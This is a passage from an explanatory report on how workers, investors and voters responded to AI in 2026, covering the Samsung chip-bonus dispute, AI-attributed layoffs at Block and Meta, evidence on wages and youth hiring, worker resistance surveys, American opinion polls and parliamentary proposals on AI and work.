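The strongest opposition to the deal now comes from other Samsung workers. About 78,000 of the company's 125,000 employees in Korea work in the chip division and could expect bonuses of roughly $330,000 each for 2026, compared with about $4,000 in the divisions that make phones, televisions and appliances, according to The Sun Daily's *Samsung minority union challenges bonus deal in court* (2026). At the May exchange rate, those bonuses are about 500 million won and 6 million won. The larger figure assumes a chip profit of about 320 trillion won and includes the older 1.5% bonus.

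Performance doesn't fully explain the gap. Samsung's contract chipmaking and chip design businesses were losing money, but their staff share in the 40% of the pool that goes to the whole division. On a pool of 30 trillion won, that comes to about 154 million won per employee, 25 times what a worker in the phone business gets. The agreement also delays the penalty for loss-making businesses by a year.

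Workers in the device division argue that they kept Samsung going when chips were losing money, and that the AI boom is now hurting them. Phones need memory, and high memory prices helped push the division to an operating loss of 800 billion won in the third quarter. When its workers marched in August, one of their slogans was "stop cutting staff". AI may therefore threaten some jobs at Samsung by raising component prices rather than by automating work.

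*"37년 헌신이 부정당했다"⋯삼성전자 수원사업장 뒤덮은 7000명의 검은 물결* (황, 2026) reports that about 7,000 of them, by the police's count, had already rallied in July. They want one bonus pool for the whole company and 1,000 shares for each member of their union. Giving that many shares to everyone in the division, about 50,000 people, would cost about 11.6 trillion won at October's price. Chip workers have reason to resist a common pool, because dividing 30 trillion won among all 125,000 employees would cut their average bonus from 384 million won to about 240 million.

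The device workers' union, Donghaeng, grew from about 13,000 members in June to nearly 31,000 in September, or 63% of the division. It had left the unions' joint bargaining team before the deal, and in June a Suwon court refused its request to suspend the agreement, according to 권 (2026), in *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각*. In August it complained to a regional labour commission that the majority union had failed its duty to represent all workers fairly. The commission could order a remedy and perhaps reopen the talks, according to 강 (2026), in *삼성 DX노조, 끝난 임금협상 뒤집을 카드 꺼냈다*.

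A third union, the National Samsung Electronics Union, has members in both divisions and had taken part in the negotiations. 박 reported on 6 December that more than 96% of those voting at a recent meeting rejected the chip bonus, and that the union plans to ask a court to stop the first payment. All the union's delegates from the chip division resigned in protest. The majority union says the agreement is valid and intends to negotiate alone for 2027. In *삼성전자, 이달에만 제6·제7노조 연이어 설립 추진*, 류 (2026) reports that workers applied to register two more unions in November, one led by a former local head of the majority union.

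People outside the big companies get none of this money. A special bonus of 384 million won is more than nine years' base pay for the average Hyundai worker, who is already well paid by Korean standards. Jo Geun-jun, who runs a labour research and advocacy group, told Liu and Seo that the AI boom had produced "an extreme form of hyper-polarization" between permanent staff at the conglomerates and the growing number of workers without job security. A bonus agreement at one firm cannot help those workers, but a national scheme might.

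### Whether profit-sharing makes workers accept machines

Workers might stop opposing new machines if they received part of the profit from them. Samsung's formula, which is far more generous than Hyundai's 15 shares, suggests how strong this incentive could be. At October's share price of 232,000 won, a bonus of 384 million won before tax equals about 1,650 shares. The third-quarter dividend alone on that many shares would have been 7.6 million won.

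But the incentive is weak for a worker whose own job is at risk. Suppose that new equipment raises the chip division's profit by 10 trillion won a year. The pool grows by 1.05 trillion, which is about 13.5 million won for each worker. A worker who loses her job to the equipment loses the whole bonus of 384 million. She is worse off on average if her chance of losing the job is more than

13.5 ÷ (384 + 13.5) ≈ 3.4%,

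and that is before counting her salary. A larger bonus gives her more to lose, so generous profit-sharing can make workers *more* hostile to machines that threaten them personally.

If a tenth of the chip workers instead retire and are not replaced, and profit stays the same, the average bonus for the rest rises from 384 million won to about 426 million. That increase is three times what they would gain from the extra 10 trillion won of profit. A fixed bonus pool therefore gives current workers a reason to accept automation by attrition and to be unenthusiastic about new hiring.

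American dockworkers' experience suggests that protection against job loss reduces opposition to automation more than a share of the proceeds does. West Coast longshoremen with a guaranteed income asked for more machines, while the East Coast union fought full automation despite its container royalties. But these are only two unions, and they differed in many other ways. A better test would compare how often workers objected at similar factories that bought the same machines, some with profit-sharing and some without.

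The Samsung dispute cannot provide that test yet, because it was not over plans to replace chip workers. In such a dispute, under the September guidelines, a union could not strike against the company's decision to introduce AI, but it could strike over transfers or changes in working conditions that the decision is likely to cause. Employers wanted the ministry to rule out strikes over transfers as well.

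## Layoffs attributed to AI, and how investors and staff respond

Most American office workers, unlike Samsung's chip workers, have no union and no factory they could stop. In 2026 many of their employers announced AI-attributed layoffs, which are dismissals the employer says it made because of AI, whether or not AI was the real cause. Shareholders sometimes welcome these layoffs, but on average share prices have barely moved or have fallen, even though the layoffs take pay away from workers and should raise profits.

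### Block and Meta

Block, the American company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February that it would dismiss more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach 2026). He expected most companies to do the same within a year. Block's shares rose by 23% in late trading that day, and the San Mateo Daily Journal reported a 17.5% rise the next day.

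Block published its quarterly results when it announced the layoffs, so the layoffs may not explain the whole rise in its share price. But the results were ordinary, so investors apparently did like the cuts. SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026) gives earnings of 65 cents a share, one cent more than analysts expected, and revenue slightly below forecasts.

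It is less clear that AI was the reason for Block's layoffs. Three weeks earlier, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) had reported a much smaller round of cuts. Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Dorsey also admitted that he had hired too many people during the pandemic, although he said he had corrected this in 2024. DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring* notes that Block had never before cited AI as a reason for layoffs. Unless Block learned a great deal about AI in those three weeks, it had other reasons too for increasing the cuts from up to 10% of its staff to 40%.

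Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that it was cutting jobs because it needed the money for AI, whereas Block said that AI could do the work of the people it dismissed. In April, Meta told staff that it would dismiss about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, on 20 May and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled, according to Ruwitch's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). It moved another 7,000 employees to other work. IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home* reports that the memo said the cuts would help to "offset the other investments we're making". Amazon had given much the same reason in January, when it cut 16,000 jobs.

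The savings were small compared with Meta's planned investments. If each of the 8,000 jobs had cost $500,000 a year, which is a generous guess, the company would save $4 billion a year. It planned to spend at least $125 billion in 2026 on data centres and other capital projects, so the layoffs would cover about 3% of that. Including the unfilled vacancies at the same cost would bring the share to just under 6% at most.

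Meta's shares fell by 2.4% on the day of the April announcement, according to SentiSense's *Meta Lays Off 10% of Staff, around 7,800 Employees, on May 20*. The fall is weak evidence of what investors thought of the cuts. The shares had risen by nearly 20% over the previous nine days, and Reuters had already reported that Meta might cut up to a fifth of its staff, so some investors must have expected the news.

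### Whether investors reward the cuts

A lasting saving on pay should be worth far more to shareholders than one year's wages. Suppose a company saves $100 million a year, pays a fifth of it in tax, and investors value the company at 20 times its yearly profit. The saving should add

$100m × 0.8 × 20 = $1.6 billion

to the value of its shares. If the price does not move, then investors had already expected the saving, do not believe in it, or have taken the layoffs as a sign that something else is wrong.

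Goldman Sachs analysts matched layoff announcements to companies' results and share prices, as Clifford (2025) reports in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*. Investors used to respond well to layoffs that came with a plan and to sell when the cause was falling sales. In 2025 most of the increase in layoffs came from companies with a respectable explanation, such as automation, but their shares still fell by an average of 2%. These companies' debts, interest costs and capital spending had grown faster than those of similar firms in their industries, while their profits had grown more slowly. Investors seem to have concluded that the companies were cutting jobs because they needed the money.

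Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American listed companies over five years. Ma writes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that the average return after a layoff announcement was close to zero, and that more than half of the returns were negative or close to zero. He names Block as an exception.

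A count by CNBC is better known but weaker evidence. Of 23 S&P 500 companies that had linked layoffs to AI, 13 were trading below their announcement-day price by 15 May 2026, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026). If each company's shares had been equally likely to rise or fall, there would have been about a one-in-three chance of 13 or more falling. The 13 had lost an average of 25%, but that figure leaves out the other ten. If those ten had gained 32.5% each, the 23 companies would have broken even on average.

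The count also compares each share only with its own earlier price. A better test would subtract the return on similar companies over the same period:

abnormal return = the company's return − the return of comparable companies.

This would make a big difference for Salesforce, a software company whose shares had fallen by about 32%. In the same months, investors were selling shares in software companies of all kinds because they feared that AI would replace the companies' products. AI can therefore reduce a company's costs while threatening its sales, so shareholders in such a company, like its workers, have reason to fear the technology.

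None of this evidence shows that investors reliably reward AI-attributed layoffs or that the layoffs are bad for shareholders. A company with rising debts might have lost much more of its value if it had kept everyone on. Little of the evidence bears on effects beyond the first few months.

### How pay in shares affects executives

Executives keep making these announcements even if the average reward is about zero, partly because companies pay them largely in shares and share options. An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price. The holder gains if the market price rises above that price, but does not have to buy if it falls below.

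An executive with stock options has more reason than an ordinary shareholder to gamble on a dramatic layoff announcement. Suppose one announcement in ten raises the share price by 17.5%, as Block's did, and the other nine each lower it by 2%. An investor with equal stakes in all ten companies roughly breaks even. If each chief executive has options to buy shares at the price on the day before the announcement, one can make a 17.5% profit on each share, and the other nine can wait for the price to rise. Their options lose some resale value, but an option can never be worth less than zero.

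Options also magnify small movements in the share price. If the fixed price is $600 and the share trades at $660, using the option brings in $60. If the share price then rises 10% to $726, the gain more than doubles to $126. The Next Web's *Meta is cutting 8,000 jobs to pay for AI* reports that Meta granted its top executives options worth up to $921 million each around the time of the layoffs. It also describes a programme that records employees' keystrokes to train AI agents. In May, Meta employees could thus see colleagues leaving while executives stood to make large gains and the company collected employees' own work as training data.

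Ma thinks executives are under pressure to show a quick return on their AI spending, and that cutting staff is the fastest way to do so. Some of the companies he studied began laying people off before they invested, to free up the money. This doesn't prove that paying executives in shares caused the layoffs. Testing that would require comparing executives with different pay packages at otherwise similar companies.

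### How many layoffs employers blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, keeps the most widely quoted count of layoffs. American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up from 43,994 in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). The figure can jump this much in a month because it depends heavily on a few large announcements, and companies may carry out announced cuts slowly or never. Procter & Gamble,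 for example, plans to use automation to cut its supply-chain staff by 20 to 30% by 2030.

From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. But total cuts fell by 41%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). These figures imply that cuts for all other reasons roughly halved, from about 1.1 million to about 540,000. AI's share of layoffs would therefore have risen substantially even if the number attributed to AI had stayed the same.

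The employers who blame AI for layoffs used to be mainly technology companies, but in November they included insurers and makers of consumer goods. AI may now be useful in more kinds of work, or blaming it may have become fashionable.

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway. In an employer survey described in Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*, nearly 60% said they emphasise AI when explaining job cuts or reduced hiring because people view it more favourably than financial trouble. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced certain roles, though 45% said it had partly reduced their need for new staff. Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, told Built In that AI is "the least bad reason companies can use". Blaming tariffs could annoy the Trump administration, and blaming weak sales could frighten investors.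 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has acknowledged that technology executives use AI as cover for layoffs, according to *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026).

Some employers cut jobs because they really believed in AI, and they turned out to be wrong. The research firm Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that Forrester expects companies to quietly reverse half of these layoffs by hiring abroad or at lower pay. A worker whose job comes back at a lower wage is worse off because of her employer's decision, even though AI never did her work.

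The counts can also be too low. A company that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce, and one that fears bad publicity can describe automation as "restructuring". The stated reason for layoffs may affect the politics of AI as much as the true one, because if employers keep telling the public that they dismissed people because of AI, many workers will believe them.

### Jobs, hiring and young workers

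AI does not appear to be destroying jobs on a large scale across the American economy. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), but one weak month can have many causes.

Companies that use AI heavily may even be hiring more. Ara Kharazian, Lisa Simon and Ryan Stevens matched companies' spending through Ramp, which provides corporate cards, with employment records from the data firm Revelio Labs. *AI Isn't Killing Jobs* (Wood, 2026) reports that the companies that used AI most were hiring faster than others. The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* reports 10% staff growth at companies that use AI intensively. The productivity effect would produce this pattern, but so would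 fast-growing companies buying more of everything, including AI. The comparison also leaves out jobs that disappear at competitors that lose customers to these companies.

The evidence on young people is more worrying, although it differs between countries. Researchers usually compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks it could do. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no fall in total staff numbers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with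 little exposure.

The French findings make sense if employers are shrinking by not replacing people who leave. If a tenth of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces only half of them, its workforce shrinks by 5% in a year, which is easy to miss in national statistics, but its hiring falls by 50%. Young people bear most of that drop because they are the ones looking for a first job. Meta's 6,000 unfilled vacancies likewise reduce hiring without layoffs.

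The Canadian findings suggest that part of the trouble is a weak job market for all young workers. The American study partly accounts for this by comparing occupations, but exposed industries such as software had also hired heavily during the pandemic and might have cut back even without AI. If AI is the main cause, the gap should widen most at the companies that adopt it, rather than across the whole occupation.

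Graduates who aren't hired have no employer to strike against, but they may have read a good deal about why, unlike most of the young men who missed out on dock work after 1960.

### Slower pay in exposed jobs

AI can also hurt workers who keep their jobs. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued for much of 2026 that AI was not putting people out of work, and in May he wrote of "zero evidence" of AI-related job losses. In July he and Sania Edlich published a study that found an effect on wages instead. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the study in some detail.

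Slok and Edlich used records of how people actually use Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, to measure each occupation's exposure. They matched 321 occupations to official figures on pay and employment from 2015 to 2025, and calculated

effect = change in exposed occupations after 2023 − change in less exposed occupations after 2023.

The subtraction removes anything that affected all occupations equally, such as a recession. By this measure, real wage growth in highly exposed occupations slowed by 6.7 percentage points, while employment showed no statistically significant change. The loss was greatest in the worst-paid occupations:

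| Occupations, by level of pay | Pay relative to less exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −10.7% |
| Second quarter | −5.4% |
| Third quarter | −4.0% |
| Highest quarter | no significant effect |

Slok and Edlich estimate that slower pay growth costs 5.8 million American workers a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. If everyone whose layoff employers blamed on AI between January and November 2026 had earned $70,000 and then spent a full year out of work, they would have lost about $10 billion in total. Slower pay growth may therefore have cost workers more than those layoffs.

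The study measures exposure to only one company's AI and leaves out more than half of the roughly 800 occupations in the official statistics. Pay in many low-wage jobs rose unusually fast after the pandemic, and if that boom ended earlier in the exposed occupations, the study's method would attribute the slowdown to AI. Lichtenberg also cites a review of the research which found little evidence of falling wages or job losses across the economy. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, concluded in July that the labour market had "not yet taken a visible hit from AI". Wages or employment could still be falling in a small group of occupations without much effect on the national average.

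Slok's explanation is that companies are keeping the productivity gains from AI. This is hard to reconcile with a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta study, cited by Ma, in which about 90% of executives said that AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. But wage growth can slow even if AI has achieved little. An employee is more confident asking for a raise when she thinks she would be hard to replace. If she and her employer both believe that software might soon do her job, she may accept less, and the employer saves money before it has used the software.

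Slower pay growth could turn more people against AI than layoffs do, because it affects more people. Workers who produce more with AI but see none of the benefit in their wages are also likely to find this unfair. But employers do not tell workers that AI has reduced their raise, so workers may not know the cause and may blame inflation, their manager or the government.

### Resisting AI without a union

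Employees who can't bargain over AI can refuse to use it, pretend to use it or complain about it. Surveys suggest that many do, but most of the surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

In an April 2026 survey, 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, rising to 44% among the youngest generation of workers. The research firm Workplace Intelligence ran the survey with Writer, which sells AI software to businesses. They questioned 2,400 office workers in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, half of them senior executives. If the 29% refers only to the 1,200 who were not senior executives, it represents about 350 people.

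The survey defines sabotage very broadly. It includes deliberately producing poor work to make AI look bad and tampering with performance reviews, which most people would call sabotage, but also entering company information into public AI tools and using AI systems that the employer has not approved. Employees who do the last two may well like AI and be impatient with the version their employer bought. Of the 29% of employees who admitted to sabotage, 30% gave fear of losing their job to AI as their main motive, which is about 9% of all employees.

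Software Finder, a website that helps businesses choose software, surveyed 1,005 American workers in June. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% said they held back because they feared becoming replaceable. Only 16% believed their company was adopting AI for its real value to the business rather than because of hype or competition. Thirteen percent had pretended to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand.

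Both Writer and Software Finder benefit if managers conclude that they need better software or more help getting staff to use it. This gives the companies a reason to choose a broad definition and a dramatic headline, though it doesn't make the survey answers false. "Resisting" could mean anything from refusing an order to not bothering with a new chatbot. The resisters in Software Finder's survey earned about 20% less than those who embraced AI ($65,645 against $81,526), but this may only mean that managers are keener on AI than the people they manage.

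Reviews on the website Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers anonymously, avoid some of these problems because nobody asks the reviewers about AI. Mentions of AI rose by 240% between May 2025 and May 2026. The share of AI-related reviews that were positive fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. Glassdoor counts a comment as negative if it appears in the box for a job's disadvantages. Unhappy people may be more inclined to write reviews.

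Workers' complaints about AI are often about something other than jobs. Fear of replacement was the most common theme in critical comments about AI, but it appeared in only 20% of them. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports that a quarter of the reviews that listed AI as a disadvantage also mentioned layoffs. In another analysis it describes, 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative at companies whose leaders talked about AI more than they put it into practice, compared with 7.2% at companies that were better at using AI than at talking about it. Much of the irritation seems to come from bad tools and exaggerated promises, which employers could fix without protecting jobs.

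Ma and his colleagues analysed millions of Glassdoor reviews and found that companies where staff felt worse about AI were also less productive. He concludes that layoffs frighten the remaining staff, who then make poor use of the AI meant to replace their colleagues. The causation could run the other way, however, since people in a struggling company are likely to be gloomy about everything in it, including AI. Ma does not oppose the technology, and he told the Miami Herald, in *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, that "we cannot delay the AI adoption". Cai, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, similarly found that companies affected by generative AI hired less, and that their employees worried more about job security and gave their chief executives worse ratings.

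If Ma is right, workers without a union have some power over how well AI works at their company, because it depends on their cooperation. But they cannot trade that cooperation for anything, whereas the West Coast longshoremen could promise to stop obstructing machines in return for $29 million. An office worker who quietly ignores a chatbot has nothing to offer her employer, and she may lose her job if the employer finds out.

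### Workers who own the companies that cut jobs

Many workers are also shareholders, usually through a pension. Public pension funds such as CalPERS, which serves California's public employees, own shares in most large American companies, including those that have attributed job cuts to AI. When Block's shares rose by 17.5%, part of the gain went to funds that invest for teachers, nurses and clerks.

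If Block made up 0.1% of an index fund, a worker with $100,000 in the fund gained $17.50. Block's own employees could have gained much more if they had received part of their pay in its shares, as is common in technology companies. An employee who owned $100,000 of Block stock gained $17,500 on the day after the announcement. That would be a welcome bonus for an employee who kept her job, but if she was laid off, it may have replaced only a few months' salary. Departing employees also usually forfeit the shares they have not yet earned.

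Members of a traditional pension plan may not gain at all when the fund's shares rise. Their pensions depend on salary and years of service, so the employer can pay less into the fund, but the members receive the same pension. If AI slows their raises or ends their careers early, their pensions will be smaller even if the fund does well.

Unions have tried to use their position as investors to influence companies. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, asked Apple's shareholders to vote for a report on the company's use of AI and any ethical guidelines it follows. The federation mentioned mass layoffs among the risks, and argued that good guidelines could save the company from costly strikes and lawsuits. Apple tried to keep the proposal off the ballot, arguing that it concerned ordinary business, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock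 markets, did not allow this. Apple's board then opposed the proposal, saying the report would be too broad and premature, and could reveal the company's plans to competitors. About 37.5% of the votes were in favour. A similar AFL-CIO proposal at Netflix that year won about 43%, also against the board's advice.

These are high figures for proposals that a board opposes, and the unions needed the support of large investors with no union ties to reach them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed the proposal at Apple. But the unions were asking for information, which an investor might want for financial reasons. If they proposed stopping profitable layoffs, they would be asking the same investors to give up money. Union-run pension funds would also find such a proposal difficult to support, because American law requires the trustees of private pension funds to put their members' retirement benefits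 first. A trustee who believed that a layoff would raise the share price could hardly vote against it to save jobs at another company.

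## American opinion and votes on AI in 2026

Office workers who cannot bargain with their employers over AI can still vote for limits on it, and so can people without jobs. In 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. Most also expect it to reduce the number of jobs, though far fewer fear for their own. In November, voters in dozens of towns restricted or banned data centres, which house the computers that run AI models, but opponents of data centres talked mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution.

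### How jobs compare with other worries

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% against 54%). Other polls found similar shares, with 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, and 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

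In the September poll, about 8 in 10 adults also said that protecting American workers should be extremely or very important in the government's approach to AI. About as many said the same of keeping AI under human control, so at least about 6 in 10 must have said it of both. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that smaller majorities gave the same weight to economic growth and to limiting environmental harm. About half did so for innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

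By this measure, people care about jobs as much as about losing control of AI, and more than about the environment. But people can call an aim important without giving up anything for it, and protecting workers would probably score well in a poll on any subject. The answers don't show which aim people would give up for another, or why they think AI is moving too fast. One man interviewed about the poll, a truck driver from Minnesota, said his main concern was job losses, including the loss of his own job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the killer robots in the film *Terminator*.

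Other polls suggest that jobs are a less dominant concern. Balara (2026) reports that in an April Fox News poll, 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a poll, published in September, in which most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Most wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

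Several polls asked whether AI would change the number of jobs in the country. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* asked about the next 20 years, and a Gallup survey with Bentley University, reported by Semafor, asked about the next ten. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CBS News (2026) and YouGov (2026) did not specify a period.

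| Poll | When | Fewer jobs | More jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | February 2026 | 63% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026 | 70% | 7% |
| CBS News | May 2026 | 65% | 18% |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 71% | 5% |
| Semafor, on Gallup | 2026 | nearly 80% | 6% |

Americans have quickly become more pessimistic. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs was 64% in a 2024 Pew poll and 56% in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll. In Quinnipiac's more recent poll, white-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect fewer jobs (71% and 73%). The youngest adults were the most pessimistic, at 81%, but two thirds of baby boomers, many of whom have retired, also expected fewer jobs.

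Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. When Quinnipiac asked 800 employed people whether they were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, 10% were very concerned, 20% were somewhat concerned, and 48% were not concerned at all. The share who were very or somewhat concerned rose to 30%, from 21% a year earlier. In the same poll, 80% of all adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. If employed people are as concerned about AI as adults overall, at least half of them worry about AI but not about losing their own job to it.

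A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June seems to contradict this. It found that 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and 37% did not, according to The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026). But that question covers more than one person. If 30% of workers fear for their jobs, and the fears of a couple who both work are independent, the chance that at least one of them is afraid is

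1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%.

This is only a rough check, because couples' fears are probably related and many households have only one worker. People may also worry more about a partner's or child's job than the partner or child does.

Most people who expect AI to take jobs but not theirs could be right, though some are probably fooling themselves. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be correct, and so would nine tenths of the workers who thought their own jobs were safe. A worker whose job is secure may still object to AI on behalf of her colleagues, children or town.

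### Whether expecting job losses makes people oppose AI

People who expect AI to eliminate jobs do not necessarily oppose it. In the Gallup survey, nearly 8 in 10 adults expected fewer jobs, but only about 4 in 10 thought AI did more harm than good, so at least half of those who expected job losses did not think it did more harm than good. People who expect job losses and oppose AI may simply distrust it in general. In a March survey of 2,500 adults, CBS News found that people who would not want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were more likely to say the military shouldn't use it for analysis.

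Since 2021, the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% at the end of 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and was 52% again in June 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, that share rose by only one point, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven.

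The average hides large differences by age, however.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 → 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% → 73% | 39% → 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% → 74% | 47% → 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% → 72% | 56% → 47% |

Concern rose most among young adults, whose views about jobs also changed most. This fits the evidence that AI has reduced hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but young adults also have other complaints. Pew reports that they largely expect AI to make creativity and human connection scarcer.

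The Economist/YouGov poll also found that 64% doubted AI's benefits would reach everyone. Respondents expected low-paid workers to lose, and high earners and technology companies to gain, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*.

Some of the discontent may come from having to use AI rather than from fear of being replaced. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 44% of employed adults use AI for work, up from 32%, and that nearly a third say their job requires it.

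### Experiments on telling people about automation

Polls can show that two opinions are correlated, but not that one causes the other. In a survey experiment, researchers give information to a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare their answers with those of the other half. Because the halves are chosen at random, the information probably caused any difference larger than chance would produce.

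The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three such experiments on American workers for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019). She told some of them how automation had affected jobs and might affect them in future. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. This counts against the idea that workers exposed to robots voted for the right because they mistakenly blamed foreigners.

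Job fears could still affect politics despite Zhang's results. Reading a paragraph about automation is a much weaker experience than seeing a colleague laid off, and people rarely change their minds about immigration during a survey. Workers who fear automation may also want something other than welfare. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Aina Gallego, Alexander Kuo and colleagues surveyed people in Spain and found little sign, in an experiment or in simple correlations, that workers worried about technology wanted more compensation. Those workers preferred to slow the technology down. Most Americans in the 2017 Pew poll also wanted limits on automation.

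Both studies predate the current wave of AI. A good test now would tell one group that AI will cut jobs, another that most of the profit will go to shareholders, and a third that developers may lose control of their models. It would tell a fourth group nothing, then ask all four about the same limits on AI. With 500 people in each group, the survey could reliably detect only differences of at least about nine percentage points. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,600 people in each group.

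### Work values and party choice

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, used a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India to study how the fear of being replaced relates to politics. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, the AI developer that supported the survey. He sorted workers by what they valued most in their jobs. A third valued purpose, learning or a sense of contributing to society; 26% valued pay and benefits; 23% valued the company of other people; and 17% valued status.

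Jacobs found no clear link in any of the four groups between expecting AI to take one's own job and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party. This differs from the European studies of robots and from the finding that educated people who feel vulnerable to technology lean towards right-wing populists. The result may differ from the robot studies partly because those studies estimated workers' exposure, which workers may not be aware of, whereas Jacobs asked people what they believed.

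Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them were somewhat less negative about its effect on their country's political system. Many of them seem to be enthusiasts who expect AI to be powerful and are pleased about it. Among workers who expected to be replaced and valued something other than pay, about half thought AI would improve the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay.

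Expecting harm to one's whole industry predicted discontent better. People who expected this judged AI's political effects much more harshly, and in Britain they were also more likely to think the political and economic system was "rigged". The first result may partly reflect a habit of answering similar questions similarly. Jacobs also says he cannot tell which way the causation runs. People who already distrust the system may expect the worst from AI. But the pattern fits the American polls, in which people worry more about jobs in general than about their own.

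Jacobs also asked workers how large a guaranteed income they would need to leave their jobs. Most said they would leave for their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. The share who would stay was 23% among people who worked for a sense of purpose and 14% among those who worked mainly for pay. Some of them might accept if the offer were real, but the answers suggest that income alone would not end opposition among people who like their work.

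Workers who thought AI was likely to take their job would accept a smaller buyout. Jacobs cannot say why, but a plausible reason is that they expect to lose the job anyway. If so, fear of AI may make workers cheaper to buy out, much as it may make them less willing to ask for a raise.

### What politicians offer

Voters can express a fear of losing jobs to AI only if a party or candidate offers to do something about it. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used a large language model to search 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for those about AI and work, and to classify what the speakers proposed.

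| Proposal | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption and investment | support for firms, infrastructure | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | a voice for workers, moratoriums, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | reskilling, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
| Compensation | unemployment insurance, basic income | 2.3% |

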